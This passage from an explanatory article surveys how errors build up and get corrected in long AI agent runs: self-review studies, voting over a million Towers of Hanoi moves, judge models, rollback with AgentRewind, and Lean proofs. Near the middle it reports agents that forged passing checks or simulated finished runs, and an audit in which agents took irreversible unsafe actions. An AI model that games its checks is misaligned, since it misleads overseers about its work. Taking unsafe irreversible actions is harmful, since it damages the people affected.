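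The flat stretch probably means that METR's 30-minute tasks are not much harder for AI than its two-minute ones. If it instead showed how risk changes during a single run, agents would be at high risk of failing in the first two minutes, fairly safe for almost half an hour, and then at high risk again.

### Horizons at 80% and 99%

Much useful work requires a success rate far above 50%, where estimates depend most on the choice of curve and the data are least useful for making that choice. Ord reports that the Weibull and log-logistic curves fit METR's data about equally well, with the log-logistic slightly ahead, but that the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible before considering the data, but concludes that the 99% horizons are very uncertain.

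METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. If 1% of the tasks had a faulty scoring program, even a perfect agent would only just reach 99%. METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow at a similar pace to the 50% and 80% horizons, which have followed very similar trends. METR could be right about the growth rate even if nobody knows how long the 99% horizon is today.

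The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found makes some horizons hard to estimate precisely, even at 80%. Suppose a model solves 82% of two-minute tasks and 78% of 30-minute tasks, so its 80% horizon lies between those lengths. Measured success rates two points higher at every task length would put the horizon at 30 minutes, and rates two points lower would put it at two minutes.

An "80% horizon" can mean the task length at which an agent succeeds in 80% of attempts across all tasks, easy and hard, or the length at which it has an 80% chance of succeeding on a task of typical difficulty. The first is shorter because including unusually easy and hard tasks flattens the curve of success rate against task length, so the curve reaches 80% at a shorter length. According to Zhao, Jonas Moss (2026) modelled these differences in difficulty and found that they change the 80% horizon by about a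 factor of ten.

Both versions are correct. A company that sends an agent a mix of two-hour jobs needs the first. Someone who knows that a particular job is typical for its length would do better with the second, because the first would make the agent look much less reliable than it is on that job.

### Observing one task at several lengths

Zhao concludes that a better curve will not settle the question and proposes observing the same task at several lengths, with repeated runs. Researchers could take a programming task that takes a person eight hours and add automatic checks at the points a person would reach after one, two and four hours, to see which runs are still correct at each point. Suppose 100 runs begin, and 80 are correct after the first hour, 64 after the second and 41 after the fourth. If no runs recovered from errors in between, the hazard would be steady, because about a fifth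 of the remaining runs would fail in each hour.

Even then, the runs that survive might differ from those that fail. Some agents may choose a bad plan in the first few minutes, and their runs would drop out early, just as hard tasks do in METR's curve. To remove this effect, researchers could save a single run at two hours and again at four, continue it many times from each point, and compare how often the copies fail in the next hour.

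A rising hazard could still mean that the later part of the task is harder. Researchers could check by giving a fresh agent the correct work from the four-hour point and a short description of what remains, but not the history of the run. If the fresh agent fails as often as the original, the later work is probably harder. If it fails less often, something in the long history is causing failures. The cause could be the history's length or the mistakes in it, a distinction Sinha and colleagues tested with running totals. To separate the two, Zhao suggests planting errors in some of the runs, which would also show how often agents recover.

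## What corrects errors during a run

Agents often don't use evidence of their mistakes, as the failed runs above showed, but recovering takes more than using that evidence. An agent has to notice that something is wrong, find the step that caused it, repair the damage, and avoid repeating the mistake.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent did not fully repair its own mistake. GPT-5.4 mini had to fix part of Astropy, a software library for astronomers, and then catalogue a set of image files. Six of the files were deliberately malformed to test that the library would still reject them, and the agent had to leave them unchanged. It fixed the library but ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six files with valid images. The agent later made new malformed files, which the library correctly rejected. However, their contents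 did not match the originals, and the run ended with nine of ten requirements met.

In the runs that Rahman and colleagues labelled, agents were about as likely to solve the task whether or not they noticed their first mistake. In software engineering, they solved it 76% of the time in both cases. In terminal tasks, they solved it 18% of the time when they noticed and 16% when they didn't. Agents may mainly notice the mistakes that cause the most trouble, which would hide some of the benefit of noticing, and Rahman and colleagues call their recovery findings "directional" because the samples were small. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught their first mistake in only about one run in seven.

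### Asking a model to check its own answer

The cheapest form of correction is to have the model review its own work. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, criticise the answer and then answer again, with no outside information. Accuracy usually fell:

| Model and questions | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
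|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, school mathematics | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

Earlier studies had reported gains from review, partly because they used the correct answers to decide when to stop reviewing, so a review could never make a correct answer wrong. With that help, GPT-4's score rose from 95.5% to 97.5% on the mathematics questions. Another study had started from a poor prompt. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8%, and reviewing its answers lowered the score to 75.1%.

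A little arithmetic shows why good models have so much to lose. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, f the share of wrong answers that a review fixes, and d the share of right answers that it damages. Accuracy after the review is

a × (1 − d) + (1 − a) × f,

so the review helps only if (1 − a) × f is greater than a × d. Suppose that GPT-4, at 95.5%, fixed half of its wrong answers. That would add 2.25 points, and damaging just 2.4% of its right answers would cancel the gain.

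Training can reduce the damage. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, first tried training Gemini 1.5 Flash on recorded corrections. The model got better at fixing the recorded mistakes but worse at fixing its own, a mismatch much like exposure bias. Their method, SCoRe, has the model write both attempts during training. It first improves the second attempt while keeping the first close to the original model's, and then rewards progress from one attempt to the next. These are the results on competition mathematics, as shares of all problems:

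| | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| After training | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

On a second attempt at the mathematics problems, the original model's accuracy fell by 11.2 points, while the trained model's rose by 4.4, an improvement of 15.6 points. Of these, 14.4 came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong answers. In programming, a different Gemini model already gained 3.0 points on a second attempt before training. Training raised that gain to 12.2 points, mostly because the model corrected more wrong answers. Further attempts at the mathematics problems helped only slightly before accuracy levelled off.

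Models may also fail to correct mistakes that they are able to recognise. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. A model that readily corrected a user who wrote that 1 + 1 is 3 would let the same statement stand in its own answer. Tsui measures this blind spot as

1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error).

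A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its rate of right answers falls when the error is its own rather than a user's. If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 28% of the time after its own, its blind spot is 65%. The average for 14 open models without reasoning was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

Tsui attributes the problem to training examples. Half or more of the conversations in ordinary training sets contain no correction words such as "Wait" or "However". In two large sets written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 in one and 170 in the other. Tests with planted errors overstate the hidden ability, though. Models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of their own uncorrected errors when Tsui showed them those errors.

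*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) tested a range of correction methods on common sense, mathematics and programming tasks. The methods could raise accuracy, especially on complex problems, but reasoning models gained little from them and took much longer. These models already do some checking as they reason, which may also help explain why they resisted earlier errors in the running-total task.

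*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) separately measures how well models detect, locate and correct errors. GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger DeepSeek model did. The paper proposes that strong models make "deeper" errors. A strong model gets the easy problems right the first time, so the errors left for it to review come from harder problems, and its lower correction rate needn't mean that it is worse at checking.

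### Tests and second opinions

Suppose a model gets 10% of steps wrong, half through random slips and half through a false assumption that recurs every time. Asking it again, however often, can remove the slips but will leave 5% of steps wrong. A failing test can expose both kinds of error, because its result does not depend on the model's assumptions.

Having copies of the same model criticise each other doesn't remove this limit. Huang and colleagues compared this kind of debate with simple voting, using GPT-3.5 on school mathematics. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time. Three copies that debated for two rounds, writing nine responses in all, were right 83.0% of the time. The most common of nine independent answers was right 88.2% of the time, so voting was more accurate with the same number of responses.

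The agent runs studied by Rahman and colleagues suggest that outside feedback can matter a great deal. In their reasoning, software agents overlooked the first mistake in 76% of cases, yet they solved the task in 72% of the runs with a mistake. They often learned what they had missed from a failing test or an error report, and a passing test confirmed the repair. Agents working in a terminal noticed their mistakes more often but solved the task in only 19% of the runs with a mistake. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, but the tasks also differed in other ways, and nobody removed the tests from the software tasks to measure their effect.

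Tests catch only the errors their writers anticipated, and an agent that can edit its own checks can get around them. Rahman and colleagues found agents that simulated a finished run or forged a passing check, most often in open-ended scientific tasks with no automatic check to expose the deception.

### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that uses voting to correct errors before they affect later steps. The system solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 (2²⁰ − 1) moves.

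The system used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a separate reasoning stage, and made a new call for every move. Each call contained the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move, but not the longer history of moves. The model replied with the next move and the resulting position, which the software passed to the next call. In preliminary tests, the error rate per move stayed roughly constant as the number of disks grew.

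The software discarded any reply that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Replies of more than about 700 tokens were right only about 90% of the time, compared with about 99.9% for shorter ones. The software then collected votes until one answer led every other by three.

The chance that the right answer wins can be worked out by comparing pairs of voting sequences. Suppose that each vote is right with probability p and that all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. If the right answer wins after w wrong votes, it has w + k votes, and any such sequence has probability

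p^(w + k) × (1 − p)^w.

Now swap every right vote for a wrong one and every wrong vote for a right one. The wrong answer wins this mirror-image sequence, which has probability p^w × (1 − p)^(w + k). The first probability is (p/(1 − p))^k times the second, whatever w is. Every winning sequence has such a mirror image, so the odds that the right answer wins are also (p/(1 − p))^k to 1. Its chance of winning is therefore

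1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

If votes on different steps are independent, the chance of getting all s steps right is

[1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k]^(−s).

For a million steps, the formula gives:

| Accuracy of one vote | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 | Lead of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 37% | 99.9% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 99% | Practically 0% | 36% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 90% | Practically 0% | Practically 0% | Practically 0% | 98% |

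At 99% accuracy, each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong decision about 99 times less likely. The number of votes needed rises much more slowly, with a lead of four taking about 4.1 votes per step on average. A task 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger for the same chance of success. The exponential decline that LeCun described still applies, but voting makes the error rate per step low enough that a million steps are feasible.

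The formula requires three things:

- Someone has to know what the steps are. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, and an ordinary computer program can solve the same puzzle easily. Their result concerns carrying out a plan, not finding one.
- Errors must be independent from one vote to the next.
- The right answer must be the most likely one at every step. If the model gives it only 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, a lead of three lowers its chance of winning from 40% to 23%.

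The model's errors on repeated attempts at the same move were fairly independent. In two test runs on the same 10,000 moves, it never got the same move wrong twice. In the full run, though, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than chance would predict, and one move took 18 rounds to decide. Discarding badly formatted replies led to fewer of these double errors than repairing their format and counting them as votes.

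Factual writing often fails to meet these conditions. When a model has to guess at a fact, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday, more votes won't supply the right answer. If a misconception is common in the training text, voting may produce it more often than a single answer would. Voting also takes a lot of compute when the work is divided into larger pieces, because samples have to match exactly to count as the same vote, and the chance of a match falls exponentially with the number of steps in each piece.

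### Finding the first error

Another approach is to have a separate model read the run and look for the step where it went wrong. Rahman and colleagues tested six leading models on this. On failed software runs, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, identified the exact step 26.8% of the time. On terminal tasks, GPT-5.5 did best, at 32.3%. GPT-5.5 was within three steps of the mistake in about half of the runs of each kind.

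The models also had difficulty telling whether a software run had failed at all. GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the failures, but 39% of the runs it flagged had succeeded. Its F1 score, which combines both kinds of error, was 69.9. A judge that called every run a failure would have scored 67.5, because 306 of the 600 runs had failed. Claude Opus 4.6 made the opposite error, missing about two-thirds of the failures.

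*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found that judges do worse on long runs. The team, separate from the one behind HalluHard, had people label 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs as correct, neutral or wrong. The best of 20 judges, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, labelled 81.6% of the steps correctly. It correctly identified the first error, or the absence of any error, in 65.8% of runs. Depending on the judge, accuracy on the longest quarter of runs was 11 to 22 points lower for finding the first error and 4 to 13 points lower for labelling single steps.

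A drop is unsurprising because a longer run has more places to look. Length may not be the only cause, since harder tasks and failed attempts tended to produce longer runs. These runs were short by the standards of current agents, averaging 3 to 16 steps depending on the task and outcome.

False alarms also add up over a run. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of correct steps, it will raise at least one false alarm in 45% of runs with 30 correct steps. An agent that changes course after every alarm could then damage good work, as models did when they reviewed correct answers.

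A judge can be less accurate when choosing among finished runs, because it only has to rank a good run above a bad one. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model called Scout on their labels and had it pick one of several attempts at each task. This raised success on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 81.8% to 90.2%, compared with 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro picked. Most of Scout's training runs came from terminal tasks, which may have helped. The gains were smaller on software repair (75.6% to 78.0%) and on biological data analysis, which Scout had not trained on (50.1% to 53.2%). Rahman and colleagues suggest that such a judge could also stop an agent at its first mistake, but in these tests Scout only ranked completed attempts.

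### Returning to an earlier state

An agent may identify exactly where it went wrong and still be unable to undo the damage. Zhuang and colleagues' system, AgentRewind, saves a copy of the conversation and the working files each time the model makes a decision. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it can choose an earlier point, and the software restores the conversation and files from that point. The agent also writes itself a note about what it learned from the abandoned attempt.

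In the Astropy task, an agent using AgentRewind made the same mistake with the catalogue program. It then rewound to just before it ran the program, which restored the six original files and kept the finished library repairs. Its note recorded the harmful setting, and it went on to meet all ten requirements. Another agent restarted the whole task 26 times with notes from its earlier attempts. Each restart restored the original files but also the defects in the library. In some restarts the agent again failed to preserve the malformed files, and it never met all the requirements.

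On MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks that Zhuang and colleagues built, they removed one part of the system at a time. GPT-5.4 had these success rates:

| What the agent could go back to | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the agent always continued) | 62.2% |
| Files and conversation, with notes | 87.8% |
| Files and conversation, without notes | 51.2% |
| Files only, with notes | 65.9% |
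| Conversation only, with notes | 43.9% |

Restoring the conversation but not the files was worse than never going back, probably because the agent's record of its work no longer matched the files. Going back without notes also did harm, since the agent could forget what had failed and try it again.

Zhuang and colleagues also took 50 runs that had got stuck and continued each one with and without the system. With the system, 30% recovered, compared with 8% otherwise. In the two-state model described earlier, this is a higher chance of recovery, though most of these runs still failed.

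MettleBench gives this approach an advantage. Many of its tasks involve operations that ordinary tools can't undo, and after each failed submission the agent learns which requirement it has not met, so it doesn't have to detect much of the error itself. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, success rose only from 78.7% to 83.1%, or about four more tasks out of 89.

AgentRewind restores only files in the agent's workspace, so it can't recall an email or reverse a change on somebody else's server. Of the 65 unsafe actions that Rahman and colleagues found in their audit, 75% were irreversible, and some occurred in runs that the benchmark scored as solved. An error that would lead to an irreversible action has to be caught before the agent acts.

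### A proof that a computer can check

Mathematical proofs can be checked much more strictly than most work. Lean, the proof checker in Miranda's proposed test, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from results already proved. When a step fails, Lean reports where, so the model doesn't have to find the error itself. Repairs are easy to undo because proofs are text.

Suppose a proof needs 200 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. If the proof checker Lean rejects every wrong attempt, the model needs about 400 attempts on average, and the finished proof contains no wrong step. Without a checker, the chance of getting all 200 steps right the first time is practically zero. With an exact checker, errors add time, but a long proof that Lean has accepted is no more likely to be wrong than a short one.

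Lean can reject a faulty step, but it can't detect that a model's whole plan is hopeless. It also checks the proof only against the formal statement, so people still have to confirm that this statement expresses the theorem they meant to prove.
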